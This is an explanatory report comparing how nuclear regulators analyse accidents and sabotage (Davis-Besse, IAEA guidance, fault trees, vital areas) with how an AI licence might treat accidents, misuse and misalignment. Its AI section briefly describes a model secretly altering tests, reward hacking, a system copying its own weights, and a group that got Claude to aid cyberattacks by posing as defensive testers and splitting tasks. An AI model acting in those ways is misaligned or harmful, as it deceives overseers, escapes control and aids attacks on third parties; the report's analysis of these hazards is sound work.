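# Nuclear safety and nuclear security, and whether an AI licence should analyse accidents and misuse together

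## What nuclear regulators mean by safety and security, and the question for AI

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting their consequences. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. The two fields developed largely separately, with their own rules, methods and specialists, although at a power plant both aim to prevent a large release of radioactive material. The most capable AI models can also cause harm through accidents or deliberate misuse, so anyone analysing their hazards has to decide whether to study the two together.

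A security measure can reduce safety. For example, a locked door that delays an intruder also delays an operator running to a valve.

Operators at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, had to make that run in the early morning of 9 June 1985. One of the two main pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped while the reactor was at 90 per cent power. The reactor shut down automatically thirty seconds later, but a core keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the steam generators need water to carry it away. Two steam valves then closed when they should not have, cutting off steam to the other main pump. An operator who meant to start the backup pumps early pressed the wrong two buttons, which cut the steam generators off from those pumps. The backup pumps then ran too fast and shut down automatically.

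*Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), a report by a team from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reconstructs the next few minutes. By 1:44 a.m. the control room staff had tried everything they could from their panels. The equipment they needed was in locked compartments deep in the plant. Two operators ran, against company rules, down three levels to the pump room, whose only entrance was a padlocked sliding hatch. The one behind threw the keys ahead so that the hatch would open sooner. Others went to two valves that were chained and locked. On the way, one operator worried about having no key to the valves, and about the plastic card for the doors in between, because the cards sometimes failed.

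The steam generators went without water for nearly twelve minutes. The NRC team judged that operators need to correct such an event within about thirty minutes to an hour, and they did so here with no abnormal release and no major damage. The team found that the locked doors and valves could have hampered the operators significantly, but it recorded no delay that the locks caused. Some of the locks may not have been there for security, since plants also lock valves to keep people from moving them by mistake.

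### The definitions

The usual definitions come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna founded in 1957. The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and publishes safety standards and security guidance, which member states may choose whether to follow. It also runs checks, called IAEA safeguards, that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. These are separate from both safety and security, and they seldom interfere with safety at power plants.

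Two expert groups advise the IAEA on nuclear safety and security. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) draws its members from regulators, industry and research. The Advisory Group on Nuclear Security (AdSec) advises the agency's Director General on terrorism and other malicious acts. INSAG, with AdSec's help, wrote *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24, 2010). The two groups then jointly wrote *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (April 2023). Both are IAEA reports, but they give the advisers' views, which are not necessarily those of the agency or its members.

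INSAG-24 takes its definitions from the agency's 2007 glossary. Safety means achieving "proper operating conditions" and preventing accidents or mitigating their consequences, thereby protecting workers, the public and the environment from "undue radiation hazards". Security means preventing, detecting and responding to "theft, sabotage, unauthorized access, illegal transfer or other malicious acts" involving radioactive material or the facilities that hold it.

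INSAG distinguishes safety from security by cause. Safety specialists study unintended events, such as earthquakes, floods, broken pipes, power cuts and misapplied procedures, while security specialists study deliberate acts by people who mean to steal or do damage and will try to get round any protection they find. Safety and security have the same purpose, and INSAG presumes that the acceptable level of risk is also the same, whether the cause is a fault or an attacker.

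In its current glossary, the IAEA (2022) now defines security in terms of "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" and keeps the older wording only as a second, bracketed definition. It says there is "not an exact distinction" between safety and security, but describes security as concerning intentional actions by people and safety as concerning harm from radiation "whatever the cause". On that reading, safety is the broader subject, and a release caused by sabotage is a matter of both safety and security.

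The choice between these readings matters in practice because a regulator who sorts events by cause has to know the cause, while the people who have to cool the reactor cannot wait to find out. AdSec and INSAG point out in the joint IAEA report that early in an emergency nobody may know whether an accident or an attack is under way.

### Why there are two tracks

If safety and security have the same purpose, the split needs some explaining. Part of the explanation is that different events prompted the rules.

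Governments broadly regarded reactor safety as their own affair until 1986, when the accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across borders. Within a year, states agreed two conventions, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and the other on helping each other after them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and a convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste in 1997. After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the IAEA's members endorsed an action plan, and in 2015 the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety adopted a declaration on how to carry out that convention.

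Nuclear security began with the fear that someone would steal highly enriched uranium or plutonium and make a bomb. The agency published its first recommendations on physical protection in March 1972, and the 1975 update still dealt only with theft. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which came into force in 1987, set obligations for material in international transport but did not specify how states should protect material in domestic use or storage.

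For a long time hardly anyone treated the radioactive sources in hospitals and industry as a security problem, because the danger of handling a strong source was thought to deter thieves. That danger is much less of a deterrent to attackers who are ready to die. Reports of smuggling in the 1990s had already exposed gaps in the rules, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led the IAEA to speed up its work on security. It adopted its first Nuclear Security Plan in 2002. In 2004 the UN Security Council, in resolution 1540, required all states to maintain border controls and policing against trafficking in weapons of mass destruction and related materials. In 2005 states adopted a convention against nuclear terrorism and an amendment that extended the physical protection convention to nuclear facilities.

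| Subject | Instrument | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 1996 |
| Safety | Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste | 2001 |
| Security | Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 1987 |
| Security | Amendment to that convention | 2016 |
| Security | International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism | 2007 |
| Security | UN Security Council resolutions 1373 and 1540 | 2001 and 2004 |
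| Both | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 1986 |
| Both | Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency | 1987 |
| Both | Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources | Not binding (2004) |

INSAG-24 counts the conventions on notification and assistance as relevant to both safety and security, as does the table, but the 2023 report by AdSec and INSAG lists them under safety. Either choice is defensible, because an accident prompted the conventions but the duties to warn and to assist apply to a release whatever its cause.

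Nuclear safety law and nuclear security law differ in content as well as history. The security conventions require states to make certain acts punishable, and the safety conventions have no equivalent requirement. Security law also has to deal with material that has left regulatory control and may turn up at a border or in a scrapyard.

The division continues inside the IAEA, which publishes its safety standards and its security guidance as two series. Five committees and a commission work on the safety series, while one committee works on the security series, which began only in 2006. A joint task force that began work in 2009 set out a long-term vision of merging the two, but according to the 2023 IAEA report they had still not been merged. This history explains why there are two sets of rules, but it is weak evidence that accidents and attacks need separate analysis, because some of the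 separation may reflect when particular disasters happened.

### The basic vocabulary

Several nuclear terms recur in any comparison with AI, and the night at Davis-Besse illustrates most of them.

An initiating event is the failure, mistake or hostile act that starts a sequence leading to harm. At Davis-Besse, it was the first pump stopping. If a saboteur had stopped the same pump, that would also have been an initiating event, and the steam generators would have needed water just as urgently.

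Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. In safety, the layers are preventing faults, controlling faults, containing accidents, and taking emergency measures outside the plant. In security, they are what an attacker has to overcome or circumvent. Davis-Besse had backup pumps in case its main pumps failed, and a smaller electric pump in case those failed too. As a last resort, operators could release hot coolant from the reactor system while pumping in fresh water. The shift supervisor held off on this step, which would have meant days of shutdown and cleaning up.

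A design basis accident is one that a plant must be shown to withstand within set limits. The operating company defines these accidents and the regulator reviews them. So many things failed at once at Davis-Besse that the NRC team classed the event as beyond the plant's design basis.

A design basis threat is the state's description of the attackers an operator must be able to defend against, with details such as their number, weapons, explosives, information and contacts inside the plant. The state writes it because it has the intelligence about who might attack, and it can revise the description as the danger changes. The operator will need police or soldiers to defend against a stronger attack. An attack of the kind the state describes could also cause a design basis accident or something worse, which connects the two design bases.

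### The question for AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. People often use "AI safety" to cover all the dangers of such models, which is broader than what nuclear regulators mean by "safety". To compare the two fields, it helps to separate three sources of harm.

An accident is harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it and without the system pursuing it. For example, a model that maintains a company's software might delete live customer records because it mistakes them for test data. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system, for instance by having it write the code for a cyberattack. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing ends, or using means, that its developer and user did not want. A small example would be a model that is told to make a program pass its tests and secretly alters the tests.

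Accidents and misuse have fairly clear nuclear counterparts, but misalignment does not, because a reactor has no goals. Misalignment resembles an accident in that no person wanted the harm, and an attack in that the AI system may be working around the protective measures.

In this report, misuse safeguards are measures that stop users getting harmful help from a model, such as refusals, filters and account checks. They are unrelated to IAEA safeguards. Model security means protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the systems around it from theft and tampering.

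If frontier models were licensed, a developer would need permission from a public authority before training a model, using it internally or releasing it, depending on the law. Like a nuclear regulator, the authority would set requirements, carry out inspections and be able to suspend the licence.

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction seems to require a full licence of this kind. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not make them wait for a permit. Bills on frontier models are pending in the United States. China comes closer, because providers of many generative AI services must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities, but this duty applies to offering services to the public, not to developing models.

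A licensing authority would use a hazard analysis, a systematic study of how the system could cause harm, to decide what protection to require. It would have to say what kind of analysis it wanted. There are three broad options, and the example of the locked door shows how they differ.

The authority could ask for separate analyses of accidents, misuse and misalignment, each with its own method and possibly its own staff. This option is closest to the traditional nuclear arrangement. In the nuclear case, security staff would calculate how long the door delays an intruder, and safety staff would calculate how soon an operator can reach the valve. Someone would also have to identify that both calculations involve the same door.

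It could instead require one merged analysis. The developer would start with the harmful outcomes and trace every route to them, whether it began with a fault, a hostile user or the model's own conduct. The analysis would list the door once and describe its effects on both the intruder and the operator.

Alternatively, the licence could ask for a shared core with separate parts. The developer would describe the system, the outcomes to avoid and the protective measures once, for everyone. Specialists would then carry out separate studies where the hazards called for different methods or degrees of secrecy. At a nuclear plant, for example, everyone would use the same plan showing where a door is, but only the security staff would have the details of how to defeat its lock. This option still needs a definition of what belongs in the core. Estimates of likelihood, for example, could plausibly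 go either there or in the separate studies.

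## How nuclear analysis treats an accident and an attack

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant lost both of its main pumps and then its backup pumps within minutes. A safety analyst would ask how often such a combination of failures is likely to occur, while a security analyst would ask whether someone could cause it on purpose and what would stop them. Their calculations differ, but both can start from much the same description of the plant.

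### Estimating how often accidents happen

A probabilistic safety assessment, which American documents usually call a probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how often accidents will occur. Analysts build it from event trees, fault trees and failure rates. A Level 1 assessment stops at damage to the reactor core. Levels 2 and 3 also estimate what escapes from the plant and what harm it does. Level 1 is enough to show the method. The failure rates and frequencies below are illustrative and describe no real plant.

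Analysts begin by listing initiating events, such as a break in a large pipe carrying the reactor's coolant, and estimating how often each will happen. They might estimate that the pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation. No reactor has run that long, so they base such estimates on pooled experience, engineering models and judgement.

An event tree then sets out what could follow the initiating event. It branches at each system that is supposed to respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees* (Varnado and Whitehead, 2008), a guide written at Sandia National Laboratories for the NRC, includes a simple tree for a large pipe break. The emergency cooling system first has to inject water into the reactor, and later has to recirculate the water that has spilled out and collected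 below. If either step fails, the core is damaged. A last branch, on whether the containment building holds, separates core damage alone from core damage with a release.

The probability at each branch of the tree comes from a fault tree. A fault tree starts from the failure of a system and works back to the component failures that would cause it. An OR gate means that any one of its inputs is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. In one of Varnado and Whitehead's examples, the injection system has two pumps, and one is enough for a large break. The pumping therefore fails only if pump A and pump B both fail, which is an AND gate. Pump A fails if it does not start, starts and then stops, or has no power, so these causes go under an OR gate. Suppose that these causes together make each pump fail once in every 100 demands, a demand being an occasion when the plant needs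 the pump to start.

If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail together is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Real pumps have things in common, however. They may contain the same defective part, or the same technician may have made the same mistake on both. Engineers call these common cause failures. Suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures are of this shared kind and always disable both. Each pump's failure probability of 0.01 then divides into 0.0005 for shared causes and 0.0095 for its own. The chance of losing both is:

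0.0005 + (0.0095 × 0.0095) ≈ 0.00059, or about 1 in 1,700

When one pump failure in twenty has a cause that disables both pumps, losing both is nearly six times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent, and shared causes account for about 85 per cent of that probability.

To finish the calculation, suppose that injection fails only when both pumps fail, and that recirculation fails once in 1,000 demands. The expected frequency of core damage from this initiating event is the frequency of the pipe break multiplied by the chance that one of the two responses fails:

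0.0001 per year × (0.00059 + 0.001) ≈ 0.00000016 per year

That is about once in six million years. The analysts repeat this for every other initiating event on their list and add the results.

Nobody can observe a plant for long enough to check a figure of once in six million years. The method is useful because it breaks such a rare event into smaller ones that people have seen, such as pumps failing to start. It also shows which improvements would help most. Here recirculation contributes more to the risk than the pumps do, so an operator with money for one improvement should look at recirculation first. The method's main weaknesses are that the list of initiating events may be incomplete and that the estimates of shared causes of failure may be wrong.

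Frequencies are only part of safety analysis. According to INSAG-24, a report by the IAEA's safety advisers, probabilistic methods often complement deterministic ones, which rest on expert judgement and operating experience. Operators analyse design basis accidents under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The single failure criterion also requires designers to ensure that safety functions survive the loss of any one set of equipment, however reliable.

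### Showing that a defence holds

Security analysis starts with the design basis threat. Under IAEA guidance from 2021, the state bases it on a study of the motives, aims and capabilities of possible adversaries, including their computer skills. Some adversaries may already work at the plant, and others may take a job there to get in. A design basis threat might be, for example, six attackers with rifles and explosives, helped by an employee who knows the layout.

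States can write different design basis threats for different kinds of facility. For less dangerous material, they may use a simpler representative threat statement, which the regulator turns into fixed requirements.

A state's choice of which attackers to include in the design basis threat is partly political. The IAEA expects states to balance caution against cost and disruption to operations, and recognises that they may also consider public perceptions of risk. Some attackers identified in the state's own assessment will therefore probably be left out, although the operator may still have to help the state defend against them.

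The operator then works out with the regulator how the attackers might proceed, and designs protection that will deter, detect, delay and respond to them. Much of this work involves comparing how long the attackers are delayed with how long guards take to reach them. Suppose an alarm sounds when intruders cross the fence, doors and walls then delay them for nine minutes, and armed guards reach them in six. The defence works on that route. If a weak door on another route cuts the delay to five minutes, the defence fails there, even if nobody has ever tried such a route at any plant.

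The operator also has to test the protection. The IAEA's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024) recommends a vulnerability assessment in two stages. Assessors first check that the protected areas allow guards to detect intruders and arrive in time, then consider whether the attackers in the design basis threat could still damage what is inside. If they could, the operator can fortify the area, make the equipment more robust, or change which safety functions the plant relies on. Plants can also stage mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises. In Britain, a guide from the Nuclear Institute recommends a new assessment after any major modification to the site or change to the design basis threat.

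Nobody assigns a frequency to the attack at any point in this procedure. INSAG-24 says only that security analysis is customarily deterministic because "it is difficult to apply probabilistic techniques". Part of the difficulty is that attacks on nuclear plants are rare, whereas pumps fail often enough to leave records. Attackers, unlike pumps, can also look for the plant's weakest point and respond to the defence. If the operator strengthens one door, attackers may choose another, so even a good record of past attacks would be a poor guide to the next one.

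Specialists still dispute whether anyone can usefully put probabilities on terrorism. Safety and security analysis are less separate than they were in 2010. In a joint 2023 report, the IAEA's safety and security advisers wrote that elements of probabilistic assessment were becoming useful in security, and that the area needed more work.

Without a frequency, it is hard to apply INSAG's presumption that the acceptable risk is the same whether a fault or an attacker starts the sequence. Suppose that a regulator accepts core damage from accidents once in 100,000 years, and that a plant's defences would fail against one in ten attacks of the kind in the design basis threat. The risk from attacks would meet the same standard only if such attacks came no more than once in 10,000 years:

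0.0001 attacks per year × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year

The presumption is a reasonable principle, since people living near a plant are owed the same protection from accidents and attacks, but a licence applicant has no way to show that attacks are rare enough to satisfy it. In practice, the design basis threat is a very crude substitute for a frequency. The operator must fully account for any attack within it, however unlikely, but its own defences need hardly account for attacks beyond it.

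### Average loss and worst loss

The difference between the two kinds of analysis is easy to write down. Let *d* stand for the design of the plant, including its defences, and let *L*(*x*, *d*) be the loss if event *x* happens to a plant with that design. A safety analyst has a list of possible failures, each with a probability *p*, and calculates the average:

expected loss = *p*₁*L*(1, *d*) + *p*₂*L*(2, *d*) + *p*₃*L*(3, *d*) + …

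A security analyst has a set *A* of attacks that the adversaries in the design basis threat could carry out, and looks for the most damaging:

worst loss = the largest value of *L*(*a*, *d*) for any attack *a* in *A*

The core damage frequency in the pipe-break example is a simple version of the average. Each case of core damage is a loss of 1, everything else is a loss of 0, and the weights are yearly frequencies. On the same scale, the worst loss is 0 if the defence stops every attack in *A*, and 1 if at least one succeeds.

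These formulas lead to different priorities for improvement. If there are ten equally frequent routes to core damage and engineers eliminate nine, the average falls by 90 per cent, but the worst loss does not change because attackers can use the tenth. A newly discovered failure that happens once in a billion years adds almost nothing to the average, but if attackers can cause it deliberately, it may be enough for an attack to succeed.

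Suppose, for example, that the two injection pumps are in one room and an attacker with explosives gets in. Both pumps are then certain to fail. Their failure depends on whether the attacker can reach the room, not on the failure rate of 1 in 100 or the share of failures with a common cause. The layout of the building therefore becomes as important as the quality of the pumps.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that all pumps fail on demand, with 5% of failures shared | Rooms an attacker has to reach |
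|---|---|---|
| Two pumps in one room | About 1 in 1,700 | 1 |
| Three pumps in one room | About 1 in 2,000 | 1 |
| Two pumps in separate rooms | About 1 in 1,700 | 2 |

A third pump in the same room makes an accident only slightly less likely, because the shared causes in this example disable all three pumps, and it does nothing against this attacker. Moving one of the two pumps to another room makes the attacker's job harder. It may also prevent some accidents, since a fire or flood in one room would no longer reach both pumps, but the calculation in the table doesn't include that benefit.

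According to INSAG-24, redundancy benefits security as well as safety, because attackers have to hit several targets to cause a release. The table shows that this benefit depends on the distance between the targets. The 2024 IAEA guidance accordingly suggests putting redundant safety equipment in different protected areas, which is much easier while a plant is still being designed.

The search for the worst loss assumes that the attackers are well informed. Varnado and Whitehead therefore do not let analysts leave out a tray of cables on the grounds that an intruder would not know which ones to cut. Real attackers may know less, so the method can overstate the danger within the design basis threat. It can also understate the overall danger, because it covers only the attacks in *A*, and the state may have defined *A* too narrowly.

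Safety analysts sometimes reason much as security analysts do. When an operator shows that a plant can withstand each of its design basis accidents, it does not factor in how frequent the accident is, and the demonstration fails if the plant exceeds the limits even once.

### Reusing the safety model

If losing certain equipment would damage the reactor core, it would do so whether an accident or an attack caused the loss. A security analyst can therefore reuse the fault trees from the safety assessment. Varnado and Whitehead do this, keeping the logic of the trees and discarding the probabilities. Their method is a working example of safety and security analyses that share a central part and keep the rest separate.

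A very small fault tree is enough to show the technique. Suppose that pumps A and B both draw on a single water tank, C. The core suffers damage if the plant loses the tank, or if it loses both pumps:

Harm = C OR (A AND B)

A cut set is any group of losses that is sufficient for harm. It is minimal if removing any loss from it would make it insufficient. In this tree, {A, B, C} and {A, C} are cut sets but not minimal ones, because losing C alone is enough. The two minimal cut sets are {C} and {A, B}.

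A safety analyst would attach probabilities to these sets. If the tank fails once in 100,000 demands and both pumps fail together about once in 1,700, losing both pumps is nearly sixty times as likely as losing the tank. The pumps therefore deserve most of the attention, and in a large model the analyst might set a probability cut-off and drop the tank from the analysis.

A security analyst treats the minimal cut sets as target sets, the groups of equipment whose combined loss would cause the harm. Varnado and Whitehead specify that the analyst should not exclude any set for having a low probability. The tank therefore stays on the list, and it may be the more attractive target because an attacker has to destroy only one thing.

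To block every route in the tree, the operator has to protect at least one item in each target set. C is the only member of its set, so it needs protection. From {A, B}, either pump will do. The same answer follows from turning the expression for harm into its opposite, which involves swapping AND with OR and replacing each loss with its prevention:

No harm = (C protected) AND (A protected OR B protected)

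| Operator protects | Attackers can still disable | Harm? |
|---|---|---|
| C and A | B | No |
| C and B | A | No |
| A and B | C | Yes |
| C only | A and B | Yes |

Leaving one pump outside the most heavily guarded area is an attractive saving for the operator. But if the operator protects C and A and the attackers destroy B, the plant depends on pump A, which fails once in 100 demands. Varnado and Whitehead tell analysts that they need not assume a random failure at the same time as an attack, so their method treats the protected pump as certain to work. They partly compensate later by suggesting that operators prefer combinations with more reliable equipment, a choice that can use the failure rates the security analysis discarded.

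### From equipment to vital areas

Rooms are easier to guard and lock than individual valves. A vital area is a zone that gets extra protection because sabotage of its contents could cause an unacceptable radioactive release. US rules require plants to keep vital equipment in such areas, and Varnado and Whitehead set out a procedure for finding the smallest set of areas that gives adequate protection. The 2024 IAEA guidance follows largely the same steps.

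Analysts start with each store of radioactive material, assume that sabotage succeeds completely, and ask whether the release could exceed thresholds set by the state. At a power plant, the main stores are the reactor core and the spent fuel pool. The IAEA distinguishes "unacceptable" consequences, which call for some physical protection, from "high" ones, which call for designated vital areas.

Next, the analysts list the initiating events that an attacker could cause and the systems that would normally control each one. Some events are too severe for any of the plant's systems to handle, so the analysts model each of these as a route to harm by itself. For the others, an attacker has to cause the event and also disable the systems that would respond.

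An event tree from the safety assessment supplies these combinations, after some trimming. In the pipe-break tree, Varnado and Whitehead remove the branch about the containment building, because in their method sabotage has succeeded once the core is damaged, whether or not the building holds. They then join the events along each path to damage with AND, and join the paths to one another with OR. The result amounts to this:

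Core damage = pipe break AND (injection disabled OR recirculation disabled)

The fault trees for individual systems also need changes. It no longer matters whether a pump fails to start or stops after an hour, so analysts can merge the two into "pump disabled". But they must add every place from which someone could disable the pump. An intruder could damage the pump itself, cut its cable in another room or interfere with its controls from a third, and a cyberattack may not require entry to any room.

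The analysts build the model first, then compare it with the design basis threat and strike out acts that are beyond the attackers' abilities. They work in this order so that, if the state later describes stronger attackers, they can restore what they struck out and keep the rest of the work. They also assume that some of the attackers' acts will succeed. Varnado and Whitehead, for example, assume that the plant has lost its outside electricity supply, because an attacker can bring down power lines without coming near the site.

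The analysts then replace each act in the tree with the rooms where an attacker could carry it out. In one of Varnado and Whitehead's examples, an intruder can cut off control power to an emergency diesel generator from any of four rooms, including the reactor control room and the battery room, so the single act becomes an OR gate with four rooms under it. A team walks through the plant to check the list of rooms and look for effects that spread between them, such as flooding. Solving the tree now gives target sets made of rooms.

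An annex to the IAEA guidance works through an invented facility with seven locations. To start one kind of accident, an attacker has to enter location 8. The safety system that would control this accident has two trains, meaning two complete lines of equipment, and either is sufficient. An attacker can disable train 1 from location 1 or location 2, and train 2 only from location 2. For the system as a whole:

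System disabled = (location 1 OR location 2) AND location 2 = location 2

The system has two trains, but one intruder in location 2 can disable both, as in the room with two pumps. Locations 2 and 8 therefore make up a target set. To cause another kind of accident, an attacker must start it from location 9 and also have access to location 3 and either 5 or 6. The complete list of target sets is {2, 8}, {3, 5, 9} and {3, 6, 9}.

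To block all three, the facility has to protect location 2 or 8, and also either 3, 9, or both 5 and 6. That gives six combinations. (The annex also lists six, although its printed equation appears to repeat one and leave out {2, 5, 6}.) The set selected in the annex is {2, 3}, so guarding two of the seven locations is enough to stop every attack in the model.

The logic does not determine which of the six combinations to protect. The IAEA suggests considering the cost and effectiveness of protecting each one, and how doing so would affect safety and emergency work. Someone may have to run to a valve in one of these rooms, as at Davis-Besse, so of two combinations that are equally good for security, one may be much worse for safety.

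The NRC at first required US plants to treat essentially all safety-related equipment as vital, although its reviewers did not apply this uniformly. Researchers developed the fault-tree method in the 1970s, and analysts had applied it to every US plant by the early 1980s. In 1985 an NRC committee recommended protecting a sufficient set of areas instead of everything related to safety, but the agency did not formally adopt it at the time. Protecting everything has the advantage of depending less on the accuracy of the fault-tree model, and the IAEA still allows for plants that protect all their safety systems.

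### What the safety model misses

A set of vital areas is assured to block only the attacks that are in the tree. Safety analysts built the original tree to study accidents, and they had good reasons to leave out much of what a saboteur could do.

Safety models often exclude the sudden destruction of a thick pipe or a large tank because it almost never happens by itself, but an attacker with explosives may find it easy. Combinations of failures raise the same problem. Varnado and Whitehead describe a saboteur who moves a valve to the wrong position before causing an accident, and also disables the cable that would carry the automatic signal to correct it. A safety analyst could ignore this pair of failures because they would so rarely coincide by chance, but a saboteur can plan both. The IAEA notes that events which are independent for safety purposes may not be independent for security,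 since one attack can cause them all. An explosion, for example, might destroy every train of a safety system at once.

Other omissions come from the scope of the study. A Level 1 assessment deals with damage to the reactor core, so an analyst who relied on it alone would overlook the spent fuel pool and radioactive waste, which could also be sources of a serious release.

Hostile acts that do not correspond to the failure of any component are harder to analyse. Attackers may bring explosives and scatter radioactive material without needing any fault in the plant. They may also steal the fresh fuel containing plutonium that some reactors use, without damaging any equipment. A fault tree for core damage will not include this theft, so Varnado and Whitehead add the areas where such fuel is stored to every candidate set of vital areas.

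Attackers can also obstruct operators who are trying to recover the plant. A safety assessment can give an operator's recovery action a probability of success. In the sabotage model, the action either always works or never does. Varnado and Whitehead let analysts count on it only if there is enough time, people can enter the area, the attackers cannot interfere, the equipment is ready, and staff have approved procedures and have trained under similar conditions. The dash through Davis-Besse succeeded in time, but an analyst could not have counted on it if armed intruders had been in the building.

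The IAEA recommends four ways to find what is missing from the list. Analysts review the plant's safety documents, review vital area studies of similar plants, examine the plant's major systems and structures for ways to misuse them, and reason backwards from a release to the events that could cause it. These searches make omissions less likely but cannot prove that the list is complete. Some newer methods put failures and attacks in one model from the start. This avoids inheriting a tree made for accidents, but analysts still have to think of the attacks.

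Vital areas are also of limited use against attackers who never enter the site. For attacks by missile, drone or aircraft, which locks do not stop, the IAEA recommends a separate engineering study of whether the plant's structures and safety systems could withstand them. It leaves the identification of targets for cyberattack to other guidance, whereas Varnado and Whitehead require the vital area study to include the effects of cyberattacks on equipment.

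The two sets of guidance also differ over equipment that is out of service. Varnado and Whitehead do not require the model to include an attack during a maintenance outage. They leave that case to temporary measures, such as protecting a different room while the work goes on. The IAEA wants analysts to consider, when they identify targets, that equipment could be unavailable during an attack, by chance or because of maintenance. An employee helping the attackers may well know the maintenance schedule.

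## AI harm by accident, by misuse and by the model's own action

A pipe in a nuclear plant may fail because it corrodes or because a saboteur breaks it, but an AI model can also cause harm through its own actions. In several incidents in 2026, a model took a long series of steps towards harm that no person wanted, and worked around the limits in its way. Researchers have proposed several classifications, and whether such an incident counts as an accident depends on which one is used.

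### How researchers divide the hazards

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is mainly about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of an AI system. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its designers had not specified that vases matter. If they rewarded the robot for seeing no mess, it might also disable its own vision. Researchers call this second failure reward hacking, in which a system obtains the reward without doing what the reward was for. The paper counts both failures as accidents because the designer wanted neither. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) point out in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that the 2016 paper treated protection against malicious people as a separate but closely related field.

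Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that talk of accidents and misuse concentrates on the last step before the harm. They added a third perspective, structure, which covers the conditions that made that step likely. One example was the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Engineers had turned off its emergency brake, partly because they worried that too much braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Someone who examined only the car would find a technical failure and miss the commercial pressure behind it. Such pressure fits poorly into the hazard analysis of one model, because no single licence applicant controls it.

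Neither of these schemes gives the model's own conduct a category. Researchers at Google DeepMind did so in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can match very skilled people at a wide range of tasks. The paper names four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
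- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The difference between a mistake and misalignment is what the system knows. A model that deletes live customer records believing they are test data has made a mistake, but it is misaligned if it knows they are live and that nobody wants them deleted. Shah and colleagues did not claim that the areas are mutually exclusive. A misaligned system might, for example, recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights.

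Lin and colleagues prefer a two-way division, which is the closest to the nuclear one. AI safety covers unintentional failures and AI security covers intentional attacks. They put misaligned objectives under safety, together with software bugs and design flaws. They divide misuse between the two fields, treating reliance on a chatbot's wrong medical advice as a safety problem and tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code as a security problem.

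Lin and colleagues show why the division matters with the example of a message from Alice to Bob. Alice can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, so that Bob notices if noise on the line has corrupted it. An attacker who changes the text can calculate a new checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to catch the attacker. This is a good argument for treating noise and attackers differently, but it counts against putting misalignment under safety, because a model that alters the records of its own work is much more like the attacker than like noise.

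| Classification | What it divides by | Where a model that knowingly breaks its limits belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Whether the designer wanted the result | Accident |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) | Which part of the chain of causes to examine | Accident, possibly with structural causes |
| Shah and colleagues (2025) | Who, if anyone, knowingly caused the harm | Misalignment |
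| Lin and colleagues (2025) | Whether a malicious person was behind it | Safety |

### Customers and diversion

Misuse is the easiest category to recognise. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a group using Claude to break into computer systems. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The group told Claude it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, and broke the work into small tasks that looked harmless. People chose the victims and intended the harm, so every classification that covers misuse would count this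 case as misuse.

Unlike intruders at a nuclear site, these operators were authorised users of Anthropic's systems because they had accounts, though they were intruders to the organisations they attacked. Lin and colleagues define security as protecting an AI system from attack. This definition does not cover a customer who gets harmful help from a model that simply complies, because that customer has not attacked the AI system.

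Diversion, in which a party with permission to hold nuclear material turns it to a forbidden use, is a closer comparison. IAEA safeguards address possible diversion by states. A state with a safeguards agreement declares the nuclear material it has in use, storage and transport. The IAEA verifies that the declaration is correct and complete, and has a legal right to inspect and to ask for more information. In AI, the developer would hold the licence, so a harmful customer would be someone the licence holder had given access to its model. A developer that used its own model to cause harm would match the nuclear case more closely.

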